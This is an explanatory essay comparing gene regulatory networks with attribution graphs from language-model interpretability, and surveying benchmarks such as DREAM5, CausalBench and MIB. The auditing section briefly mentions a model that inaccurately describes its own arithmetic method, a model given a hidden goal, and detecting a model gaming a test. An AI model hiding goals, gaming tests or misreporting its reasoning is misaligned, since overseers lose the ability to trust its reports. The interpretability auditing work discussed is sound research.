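# Lessons from systems biology for reading causal graphs with thousands of nodes

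## What gene networks and attribution graphs record

Systems biology studies how the many parts of a living cell act together. One of its standard products is the gene regulatory network, a graph in which each node is a gene and each edge is an arrow from one gene to another whose activity the first gene changes. Biologists have spent about twenty-five years drawing these networks, often with thousands of nodes, and arguing over which parts to believe. Researchers who study the insides of language models now draw graphs of about the same size, called attribution graphs. An attribution graph records, for a single prompt, how pieces of a model's internal activity influence one another and the model's next word. Researchers hope to learn from these graphs what reasoning, or even what goals, produced an output.

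The interpretability paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares a trained model to an organism because in both, a simple process (training or evolution) produces intricate machinery that nobody designed. How many of biologists' working habits carry over to attribution graphs depends on what those graphs and gene networks each record, which is less similar than their drawings suggest.

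### Genes that control other genes

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can copy into messenger RNA, or mRNA, which usually serves as the template for a protein. Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same genes. A gut cell differs from a nerve cell mostly because different genes are active in it, meaning that the cell is making mRNA from them. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and raise or lower the activity of particular target genes. Since transcription factors are also made from genes, one gene can control another.

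In the textbook case, the bacterium *E. coli* has a gene, *lacI*, that codes for a protein that sits on the DNA in front of the genes for digesting lactose and keeps them off until lactose is present. A gene regulatory network represents this as an edge from *lacI* to each lactose gene, marked as repression. The edge omits the mRNA, the protein and the binding site, and records only a causal claim. Matthiessen argues in *Causal Concepts Guiding Model Specification in Systems Biology* that people who build these networks have an interventionist idea of cause in mind, in which an edge from A to B means roughly that changing A would change B.

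The direct way to check such a claim is a knockout experiment, which disables a gene and measures what changes in the cell. The gene *elt-2* codes for a transcription factor in the roundworm *C. elegans*, and early experiments made it the candidate for "master regulator" of the worm's gut. But *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* (2015), an essay on molecular systems biology, reports that worms without *elt-2* still grew something close to a normal early gut. Another gene, *elt-7*, apparently performs many of the same functions. Knocking out both genes did far more damage, though some well-formed gut cells still survived among the defective ones.

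The essay also points out that almost any disturbance to a cell changes the activity of many genes, often thousands. A knockout therefore measures the total effect of losing a gene, both direct and indirect. An edge in the network is supposed to represent a direct effect, so researchers have to work out which of the affected genes the missing protein acted on directly.

Many large gene networks start from data that is cheaper to collect than knockout data. Researchers extract mRNA from cells under various conditions and wash it over a chip with thousands of probes, one or more for each gene. The brightness at each probe gives a rough measure of how active that gene was. Researchers then look for genes whose activity rises and falls together. But as Matthiessen explains, several wirings can fit the same pattern of correlation. If genes A, B and C always move together, A might activate B, which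 activates C, or A might activate both of the others, or all three might respond to a fourth gene that nobody measured. The number of candidate wirings grows exponentially with the number of genes.

Better algorithms narrow this down but don't settle it. Bayesian network methods, for instance, draw an edge between two genes only if they stay correlated after accounting for the other genes. But finding the best-scoring network is computationally intractable, so programs search by adding or removing one edge at a time. The genes also usually outnumber the measurements by several orders of magnitude, so many networks fit the data about equally well. Biologists choose among them using outside knowledge, such as the assumption that only a few transcription factors regulate any one gene, or experiments that locate where each protein binds to the DNA. Two researchers with the same data but different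 purposes can reasonably end up with different graphs.

Researchers disagree about the edges in gene networks, but nobody doubts the nodes. The nodes are genes, and the complete list for *E. coli* has been available for decades.

### Building a substitute for the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each position separately, using units called neurons.

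A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so most researchers have avoided using neurons as graph nodes, even though they seem like the natural choice. Researchers have instead trained a more readable substitute called a transcoder, which receives the same input as an MLP and learns to produce the same output. It does this using a very large set of units called features. Only a few features are active on any token, and many match a recognizable concept such as "Texas" or "words in French".

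The graphs in question mostly go back to Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, who used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and of every later one. At layer ℓ it computes the feature activations

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

where x(ℓ) is the residual stream at that layer. Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc is the pattern to which one feature responds, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its match with the pattern clears a threshold. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what all features so far have written there:

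ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′), summed over layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the real MLP output and penalizes feature activity so that few features fire at once.

Swapping the transcoder in for all the model's MLPs gives a replacement model. It is a mediocre copy of the original because small errors in early layers distort the input to later layers, where the errors grow. On a set of prompts that excluded easy cases, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model had the same top next token as the original about half the time.

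To match the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original model on that prompt and record the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one), the scaling factors in the normalization steps, and the difference at each layer and position between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. The local replacement model holds the attention patterns and scaling factors at their recorded values and adds the differences back in as constants. Its activity and output then match the original's exactly, but only on that prompt.

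This exact match does not show that the transcoders are accurate. A transcoder that always output zeros would match just as well, because the added constants would then supply every MLP's entire output. The important measure is how much of the MLPs' output comes from the features rather than the constants.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

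The attribution graph for this prompt has four types of node:

- a token embedding for each word or fragment of the prompt, where the computation starts;
- a feature node for each active feature at each position, so that one feature active on two tokens gives two nodes;
- an error node for each correction, that is, for the part of the model's activity that the transcoder failed to reproduce;
- an output node for each likely next token, here "Austin" and its main competitors.

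Edges run from embeddings, features and errors to features and outputs. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s on this prompt. The factor w(s→t) measures how strongly one unit of s pushes t. To compute it, take the vector that s writes into the residual stream, carry it forward along every route that avoids other features (straight ahead, or through attention heads with their frozen patterns), and measure how well it lines up with the pattern to which t responds. Put another way, w(s→t) is the rate at which t's input changes when s changes and the other features stay put. This is a direct effect in the biologists' sense. An influence that runs from s through some third feature to t belongs to the total effect, and appears in the graph as a path of several edges.

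Because the method has frozen attention and normalization, and the transcoder has replaced the MLPs, everything between one feature and the next is linear. So the incoming edges of a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation h_t, the number that the feature compares with its threshold:

h_t = Σ A(s→t), summed over all sources s

In an attribution graph, unlike in any gene network, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature receives +4.0 from a "Dallas" feature, +0.7 from a "state" feature, −0.4 from an error node and +0.2 from everything else, so its pre-activation is 4.5. Halving the activity of the "Dallas" feature reduces its edge to 2.0 and the pre-activation to 2.5. If the threshold is 3, the "Texas" feature switches off.

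In the real graph, Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand and found both routes. In the first, "Dallas" features fed into "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The second was a shortcut from "Dallas" to the answer. Then, in the original model, they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". In a joint overview by five organizations on the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report the same mixture of a two-step path and shortcuts in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model from Google.

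The diagram with half a dozen boxes is the result of a long reduction. Ameisen and colleagues measured an average of 88 active features per token in the 18-layer model and 235 in Haiku. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 360 for the open model Qwen3-8B. At Haiku's rate, a ten-token prompt yields over two thousand feature nodes and more than two million pairs of them, so the edge count can reach the millions even for short prompts. Longer prompts produce larger graphs, and the open-source package *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, limits them to 7,500 feature nodes by default. Pruning removes whatever contributes little to the output, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which a person then has to reduce to the half-dozen boxes.

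### What the graph leaves out

Freezing the attention patterns makes the sums exact, but it leaves a major gap in the graph. The graph shows that information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that attribution graphs can leave out the interesting part of a computation. Their simplest example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", which shows only that the model produced the name because it appeared earlier in the prompt. Attention presumably picked out that word because it had followed "Aunt" before, but the graph doesn't show how. Researchers call this pattern induction, and older methods could explain it, so here the new graphs are a step backwards.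 Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but omits the step that singled out 1945 as correct.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly closed this gap within months. Before a final rescaling, an attention head's score for a pair of positions is a product of what is active at each, so it splits into a sum of contributions from pairs of features. The paper applied this decomposition to the Aunt Sally prompt and found that the relevant heads attended from the second "Aunt" to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers turned down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", within those heads only, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic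 aunt names. In the multiple-choice case, the heads attended more to positions where a "correct answer" feature was active.

The repair also has drawbacks. To track which head carried which edge, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders, dictionaries that describe the model's activity at each layer without imitating the MLP's computation. As a result, the edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt in question. The researchers also could not find out how the "correct answer" feature arose, because error nodes hid its inputs from other tokens.

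Error nodes leave a gap in the graph however attention is handled. Each one feeds into other nodes, but nothing in the graph feeds into it, so a path traced backwards stops there. By Ameisen and colleagues' measure of reconstruction error, these nodes stand in for about 22 percent of MLP activity in Haiku. Zhuo and colleagues' recent transcoder for Qwen3-8B beat the alternatives they tried, but it still leaves 27 percent of the variance unexplained on average and around 40 percent in the hardest middle layers. The errors are also concentrated in the parts of the graph that an investigator would most like to understand. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capitals and misspellings, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

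By default, attribution graphs also omit inactive features. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and recognizing a famous name suppresses them. Seeing that suppression would help explain why the model confidently made something up, but the suppressed features have no nodes in the graph. In gene networks, a silenced gene is still measured on the chip and still has a node, because the list of nodes comes from the genome.

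Finally, an attribution graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe such graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. Gene networks, by contrast, tend to be too general. Most of biologists' databases, Matthiessen notes, do not account for how gene activity depends on context, so a network may include edges that never operate together in any one cell.

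### Exact edges, doubtful nodes

Biologists infer the edges of a gene network from noisy measurements, so any edge might be false. Researchers calculate the edges of an attribution graph by matrix multiplication, and the same model, transcoder and prompt give the same values each time, apart from rounding. There is no sampling error and no alternative set of edges that fits the data equally well. This gives interpretability researchers an advantage over biologists, but edges are not their only problem.

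But the edges are exact statements about the local replacement model, and people want to know about the original. Ameisen and colleagues built two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one with a separate transcoder for each layer and one with a cross-layer transcoder. The per-layer graph contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer graph, features in layer 1 wrote directly to all the later layers instead of through a chain. The per-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph did not. Both sets of edges are arithmetically correct, but if these features do reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

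A graph's faithfulness is the degree to which it describes the mechanism the original model uses, and only experiments on the original model can measure it. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions). The discrepancies compounded with each further layer, so short paths in these graphs deserve more trust than long ones.

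The nodes in an attribution graph are features, which exist because they helped with reconstruction during training. They aren't necessarily units of the model's own computation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them, but each candidate was active on only some. The features also became narrower as the transcoder got larger. If genes split into narrower ones under a stronger microscope, biologists would start to doubt that genes were real units, and the same doubt applies to features.

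Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features are near copies of single neurons. For all but one of the transcoders, these near copies make up at least 40 percent of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the model's layers. The near copies behave like the MLP they replace. The remaining features vary more between training runs and don't match how the MLP's output changes when its input changes slightly. They often stand for interpretable concepts, but it is unclear whether the model computes with them.

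One response is to use neurons as nodes instead of learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features and traced circuits on them directly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that the field misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output rather than what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer.

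Neuron graphs appeal to people coming from biology because a neuron, like a gene, exists whether or not anybody has a theory about it. At the end of 2026, it was still unclear whether a graph of neurons would be small enough to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly intact. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 38 to 21.5 percent as the models grow, but the number rises about twentyfold. Neuron graphs also have to leave out weakly active neurons to stay manageable, so they too describe a substitute for the model, though a closer one than transcoder graphs do. Until it is known whether neuron graphs are practical, a node in a transcoder graph is best treated as a hypothesis with some evidence behind it, the way a careful biologist treats an inferred edge.

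### What an auditor needs from the graph

An auditor here is someone who has to judge whether a model is safe to use without relying on what the model says about itself. For example, Haiku answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Asked how, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The attribution graph instead showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit, with the two combined at the end. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a simple case of a model lacking insight into its own method. The wrong explanation was harmless in this case, but an auditor would want to know when a model wrongly explains how it reached a medical recommendation or a refusal.

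The auditor therefore wants to know the intermediate steps: whether the answer passed through "Texas" and would have changed without that step, whether the model planned ahead, and whether anything inside the model represents that it is gaming a test when it does so. Lindsey and colleagues say their methods can sometimes flag worrying reasoning that the model's responses don't reveal, and their cases include a model that researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal. They also estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Transcoders may not be the only useful tool. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that plain neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had received extra training.

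Claims that something is present are easier to test than claims that it is absent. If a graph contains a path through "Texas", the auditor can intervene on those features in the original model and see whether the answer changes. But a safety audit often needs to show that no hidden aim influenced the output, and a graph without a suspicious node is weak evidence for that. The aim could be in an error node, a suppressed feature, or whatever directed the attention heads.

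## Scoring a graph-building method against known answers

An auditor who trusts an attribution graph also trusts the method that produced it. Biologists had the same problem with gene networks. By 2010 they had dozens of methods for inferring a network from expression data (measurements of how active each gene is), and different methods often produced very different networks from the same data. The papers introducing these methods focused on cases where they worked well.

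Systems biologists addressed this problem with blind tests, in which organizers hand out data from a system whose connections they partly know and competitors submit predicted edges. The organizers compare the predictions with a gold standard, a set of edges established by other experiments. The results were often poor, partly because of problems with the gold standards. More recently, interpretability researchers have begun to build similar tests for language models.

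### What counts as evidence for an edge

Most methods score every possible pair of genes and leave the user to choose a cutoff. They differ in what they accept as evidence.

The simplest evidence is correlation, which connects A to C even when A acts on C only through B. *NetBenchmark* (Bellot, Olsen and colleagues, 2015) gives this as the reason biologists rarely rely on correlation alone to reconstruct regulation. Correlation is also symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish a regulator from its target.

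Mutual information is a more general measure of how much the activity of one gene reveals about the activity of another. For genes i and j it is

M(i,j) = Σ p(x_i, x_j) · log₂[ p(x_i, x_j) / ( p(x_i) · p(x_j) ) ]

where the sum runs over the activity levels of the two genes. It is zero when they are independent, and it picks up curved relationships that correlation misses. In practice a cutoff on M gives much the same network as a cutoff on correlation, so researchers have added corrections. A method called CLR compares M(i,j) with what is normal for each of the two genes:

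c_i = max( 0, (M(i,j) − μ_i) / σ_i ), score = √( c_i² + c_j² )

Here μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of gene i's mutual information with all the genes. Suppose M(i,j) is 0.6. If gene i averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, then c_i is 4. If gene j responds to almost everything and averages 0.5 with the same standard deviation, then c_j is only 1, and the score is about 4.1. If gene j were as selective as gene i, the score would be about 5.7. ARACNE, another popular method, instead deletes the weakest edge in every triangle of genes.

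For each gene, GENIE3 trains a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) to predict that gene's activity from the activity of all the transcription factors. It scores the edge from each transcription factor to that gene by how much the factor contributes to the predictions. The edges have a direction mostly because the user supplied a list of transcription factors. *TIGRESS* (Haury, Mordelet and colleagues, 2012) does something similar with linear regression. It refits the regression thousands of times on randomly reweighted data and scores each transcription factor by how often the regression selects it.

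The remaining methods use experiments in which researchers have disabled or weakened a known gene. The simplest, Mean Difference, scores an edge from A to C by how far C's average activity shifts when researchers perturb A. This is causal evidence, but as with any knockout, it shows only A's total effect on C.

Other algorithms search for the graph of direct effects that best explains all the data at once. GES adds and removes edges as long as this improves a measure of fit, and GIES extends it to data with interventions. DCDI searches with neural networks and gradient descent. In theory, interventions should help these algorithms a great deal, because they can distinguish between graphs that fit the same correlations. For example, knocking down B changes C if A acts on C through B, but not if A acts on B and C separately.

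### DREAM5

The best-known blind test of these methods is DREAM5, a competition held in 2010. In *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference*, Marbach, Costello and colleagues report results for 35 methods, 29 from competitors and six standard tools. The competitors received expression data from *E. coli*, baker's yeast, the bacterium *S. aureus* and a simulated network modeled on *E. coli*'s. The organizers disguised the gene names and withheld the organisms' names so that nobody could look up the answers. For each dataset, competitors ranked up to 100,000 possible edges from transcription factors to genes.

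The *E. coli* gold standard was 2,066 well-supported interactions from a curated database. For yeast, the organizers used edges with strong evidence that the protein binds near the gene and that evolution has conserved the binding site. *S. aureus* had too few known edges to score.

The organizers used two measures. Precision is the share of predicted edges that are in the gold standard, and recall is the share of gold-standard edges that the method predicted. Plotting one against the other as the cutoff loosens gives a curve, and the area under it (AUPR) is 1 for a perfect method. The other measure, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a random gold-standard edge above a random non-edge, so guessing scores 0.5. Because real edges are rare, a method can have a respectable AUROC while most of its top predictions are wrong. Haury and colleagues list the scores of five methods, given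 here as AUPR / AUROC:

| Method | Simulated network | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE3 | 0.291 / 0.815 | 0.093 / 0.617 | 0.021 / 0.518 |
| ANOVerence | 0.245 / 0.780 | 0.119 / 0.671 | 0.022 / 0.519 |
| TIGRESS, as submitted | 0.301 / 0.782 | 0.069 / 0.595 | 0.020 / 0.517 |
| CLR | 0.255 / 0.773 | 0.075 / 0.590 | 0.021 / 0.516 |
| ARACNE | 0.187 / 0.763 | 0.069 / 0.572 | 0.018 / 0.504 |

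The methods did fairly well on the simulation, poorly on the bacterium *E. coli* and little better than guessing on yeast. Marbach and colleagues attributed much of the failure on yeast to an assumption all the methods share, that a transcription factor's mRNA level correlates with the mRNA levels of its targets. They found that this holds in *E. coli* but not in yeast, probably because yeast cells do more of their regulation after making the mRNA. The yeast gold standard was also less complete, which may explain some of the gap between yeast and *E. coli*.

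No type of method was reliably best. Regression methods ranged from third place overall to fourth from last, and several that used the same regression technique scored very differently because they resampled the data differently. Each type also made its own systematic errors. Regression tends to drop a regulator when another regulator already supplies the same information. In a simple chain, this usually removes a false edge, but in a feed-forward loop, where A acts on C both directly and through B, it removes a real one. Methods based on mutual information recovered more of the loops but also added more false edges to the chains.

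### Averaging the competitors

Different types of method made different mistakes, so Marbach and colleagues combined the methods. They averaged each edge's rank across all the teams and treated the result as one more entry. This consensus came first on the simulated network, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast, and had by far the best overall score. When they combined twenty methods chosen at random, the consensus placed first or second against those methods 98 percent of the time. It worked better when the methods were of different types, and it tolerated up to about a fifth of them being bad. *EnsInfer*, a later paper on combining inference methods, also reports that its ensemble beat any single method.

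Averaging the methods' results cancels mistakes that only some of the methods make. It did not make the yeast network accurate, because all the methods relied on the same false assumption there.

The organizers then ran laboratory tests on 53 targets that the *E. coli* consensus predicted for five transcription factors but the database did not contain. For each factor, they added a chemical known to activate it and measured whether the predicted targets responded, both in normal bacteria and in bacteria without the gene for that factor. A prediction counted as supported if the target responded clearly more strongly in the normal bacteria. Of the 53 predictions, 23 (43 percent) were supported.

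The pass rate varied widely from factor to factor. For *purR*, which controls part of the cell's everyday metabolism, 10 of 12 predicted targets passed. For *rhaR*, which matters only when the sugar rhamnose is present, none did. The expression data included no experiments with rhamnose, so the methods had little evidence of what *rhaR* regulates. Missing experiments can't be the whole explanation, though, because the data also had none testing the response to copper, and 4 of 7 predictions for the copper-sensing factor *cueR* passed.

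### Do interventions help?

Biologists can now measure gene activity in individual cells, which gives them many thousands of measurements instead of hundreds, but the extra data did not solve the problem of inferring gene networks accurately. *Benchmarking algorithms for gene regulatory network inference from single-cell transcriptomic data* (Pratapa, Jalihal and colleagues, 2020) presents the BEELINE benchmark, which compared a dozen algorithms on small artificial networks, published models of real developmental processes and experimental data. Accuracy was moderate overall and better on the artificial networks than on the published models. Many of the algorithms needed a separate program to first order the cells along a developmental timeline, and the algorithms that didn't need this step were generally more accurate.

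Gene-editing tools then let researchers perturb thousands of genes in one experiment by weakening a different gene in each group of cells. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built on two such datasets from the human cell lines K562 and RPE1, with over 200,000 perturbed cells. Nobody knows the true network of either cell line, so the benchmark scores predictions in two ways. The first compares them with databases of known interactions. The second uses the perturbation data to measure, for each predicted edge from A to C, how far the distribution of C's activity moves when A is perturbed (the Wasserstein distance), and to estimate how many real effects the predicted network leaves out.

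Surprisingly, the first results showed that methods with access to the intervention data did no better than methods without it. In the published version, *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025), GIES has a mean Wasserstein distance of 0.155 on K562, compared with 0.160 for GES, which is nearly the same algorithm without the interventions.

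That verdict applied to the algorithms available at the time. The organizers then ran a competition for methods that made real use of interventions, and the winners did much better. The top thousand edges from Mean Difference scored 0.590 on K562, while no method without intervention data scored above 0.163. *PSGRN* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's winner, which starts from correlations and then retrains on its own best predictions. In its developers' own tests, the share of its top thousand K562 edges with a significant measured effect rose from 81 to 99.5 percent as the share of perturbations it could use increased from 5 to 100 percent.

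The gains are less impressive than they look. Mean Difference ranks edges by the size of the shift that follows a perturbation, and the Wasserstein score measures almost the same thing, so a high score mainly confirms that the shifts are real, not that the edges are direct. Against the databases, Mean Difference's best F1 score (an average of precision and recall) on K562 was 0.168, slightly below the 0.175 of GRNBoost, a faster relative of GENIE3 that uses no interventions. Song and colleagues' method did better against databases of known interactions, but its top 5,000 edges recovered only 6 percent of the known K562 pairs.

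*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, November 2026) tested six methods on simulated and real cells. On clean simulations with ten genes, the results matched theory. DCDI and AVICI, a neural network trained in advance on simulated networks, scored 0.90 and 0.92 on a measure that favors precision, while GRNBoost2, which makes no explicit use of interventions, scored 0.53. The advantage disappeared as the simulations became more realistic. With 40 genes and the measurement noise typical of single cells, Mean Difference did best. DCDI could not finish within 48 hours on networks of more than 50 genes.

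On real melanoma cells, Mean Difference again tended to score highest, and several causal algorithms scored close to the random baseline. When Sprengel and Velten ran the methods that could handle all 221 perturbed genes, no two predicted networks shared more than 4.8 percent of their combined edges.

The original verdict was too broad, because intervention data does help. The method that benefits most reliably is a very simple one that doesn't separate direct from indirect effects. The algorithms designed to separate them still don't do so dependably on real cells.

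### When the answer key is wrong

A method can also score low because the gold standard is incomplete. Uzun (2024), in *Approaches for Benchmarking Single-Cell Gene Regulatory Network Methods*, notes that a complete one would require perturbing every gene individually, which is currently infeasible. Scoring usually treats any edge missing from the gold standard as a mistake. The DREAM5 laboratory tests allow a rough estimate of how much this lowers scores. Marbach and colleagues cut off their *E. coli* network at 1,688 edges, where half of the predictions matched the database. If 43 percent of the other half were also real, as in the laboratory tests, the true precision would be about 70 percent. But this extrapolates from five transcription factors with very different success rates.

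Some of the listed edges are doubtful as well. Many databases record where a transcription factor binds to DNA, but the binding site alone doesn't identify the gene it controls. As Uzun explains, the compilers usually assign the factor to a gene that starts within some thousands of DNA letters of that site, although the DNA that controls a gene can lie much further away. Other benchmarks use databases of protein interactions, which cover many relationships besides gene regulation and mostly ignore differences between tissues.

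Those differences can be large. In *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling*, Hill, Nesser and colleagues (2017) blocked signaling proteins in four breast cancer cell lines under eight growth conditions and measured 35 other protein signals. For an average pair of settings, about eight of the 35 changed in one setting but not in the other. Scoring predictions against a textbook network that merges all settings would therefore misclassify some correct and some incorrect ones.

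Databases also contain more about heavily studied genes, which Chevalley and colleagues name as a limitation of their own benchmark. A method that favors these genes can score well for that reason alone, so its score is weak evidence of how well it predicts for little-studied genes, where researchers most need a method.

Simulations avoid these problems because the programmer knows every edge, but the data can be too clean. In Bellot and colleagues' comparison, a method that assumes knockout experiments scored 0.140 on simulated knockout data, close to the best result. On data from another simulator, which mixes many small disturbances, it scored 0.001, the same as guessing. Haury and colleagues tuned TIGRESS on the simulated DREAM5 network, which raised its score there from 88 to 105 but lowered its *E. coli* score from 4.4 to 3.3. The best setting for one parameter was 2 on the simulation,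 while the real networks worked best with a much larger value. Pratapa and colleagues had to write a new simulator because the usual one, applied to single cells, produced data without recognizable paths of development. With the new simulator, the algorithms whose top predictions were best on the published models also did well on experimental data, so simulations can be informative if they resemble real cells closely enough.

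When the answer key is bad, a network can also be scored by how well it predicts the effects of new interventions. Organizers of a later DREAM competition used Hill and colleagues' data to score more than 2,000 submitted networks this way. This method requires no list of true edges, but it mainly tests whether A affects C, either directly or through other nodes.

### A chip that neuroscientists could not explain

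All these tests assume that recovering the right connections will lead to understanding the system. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested that assumption on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers, while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record all 3,510 transistors without noise and interfere with any of them. They then analyzed the recordings with standard neuroscience methods.

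The methods produced many results, but together these didn't describe how the chip fetches and executes instructions, which is the explanation an engineer would give. Removing transistors one at a time revealed some that only one game needed. Each transistor does a small, generic job, such as helping to add two numbers, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor", as researchers might have in a brain study. Some transistors' activity tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, though they had no direct role in producing it. A statistical test for causal influence yielded arrows between regions of the chip.

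The study is a useful warning for interpretability, because Jonas and Kording had the same advantages as researchers who study a language model (complete recordings, no noise and unlimited interventions), and these were not enough for them to understand the chip. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of single-cell methods, suggests that the study of gene regulation also has a wealth of data but often no satisfying account of the mechanism. The chip may be a poor stand-in for a brain, though, since engineers designed it in layers that have no obvious counterpart in biology, and three games are a narrow range of behavior.

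### Language models with known circuits

In interpretability, a circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. The cleanest gold standard for a circuit-finding method is a network built to a known design. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The program might reverse a sequence or calculate what fraction of the letters so far were "x". Because the compiler sets what every component does, researchers have a complete list of the true edges, which they have never had for a living cell.

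Compiled networks have the same weakness as biologists' simulations, because their weights are far tidier than any that training produces. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained small transformers to follow a chosen circuit while penalizing any influence from components outside it. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary trained network, and the researchers still know the circuit. But the training forced that circuit on the network, and an ordinary model might solve the same task in a less orderly way.

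For models that nobody designed, researchers have used circuits that others had worked out by hand as the known answers. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested an automatic method, ACDC, on the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete a range of years with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. This test has the same drawback as scoring a gene network against a curated database. The human analysts may have missed part of the circuit, and their interventions were similar to ACDC's, so agreement may partly reflect a shared method.

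MIB, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), combines these approaches. One of its five models is an InterpBench transformer, for which it can score edges against the known circuit. The other four are ordinary language models, up to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For these, MIB checks how well the model performs with only the proposed circuit intact:

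faithfulness = ( m(circuit) − m(nothing) ) / ( m(whole model) − m(nothing) )

where m is performance on the task and "nothing" means the model with all of its edges disrupted. MIB calculates this for circuits of many sizes, so a method can't win just by keeping most of the model. Like the intervention scores in CausalBench, it needs no answer key.

The best methods either estimated each edge's effect from gradients or learned directly which edges to keep. A separate part of the benchmark tested how well methods could find where a model stores a particular intermediate quantity. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons on this task, which adds to the doubts about using learned features as nodes.

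Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied an approach like the DREAM5 consensus to MIB. They combined the edge scores of several circuit-finding methods, for instance by averaging them, and got better circuits than the individual methods produced. Averaging works on MIB, as it does on genes, because every method scores the same nodes, in this case attention heads and MLPs. Two transcoders trained on the same model have different features, so averaging their graphs would require matching their nodes first. Two transcoders of the same design may also make the same mistakes, as the DREAM5 methods did on yeast.

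### Reading gene regulation out of a transformer

For some transformers, researchers can compare a network read out of the model with biological facts. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on the gene activity of tens of millions of individual cells, with genes in place of words. Researchers can treat strong attention from one gene to another as a candidate edge in a gene network.

Kendiukhov (2026) scored such edges from both models against known regulation and perturbation experiments. The attention patterns contained biological structure, but it largely reflected which genes are active together, which is roughly the evidence biologists started with. Simple baselines that considered each gene on its own predicted what a perturbation would change better than edges from attention or correlation did.

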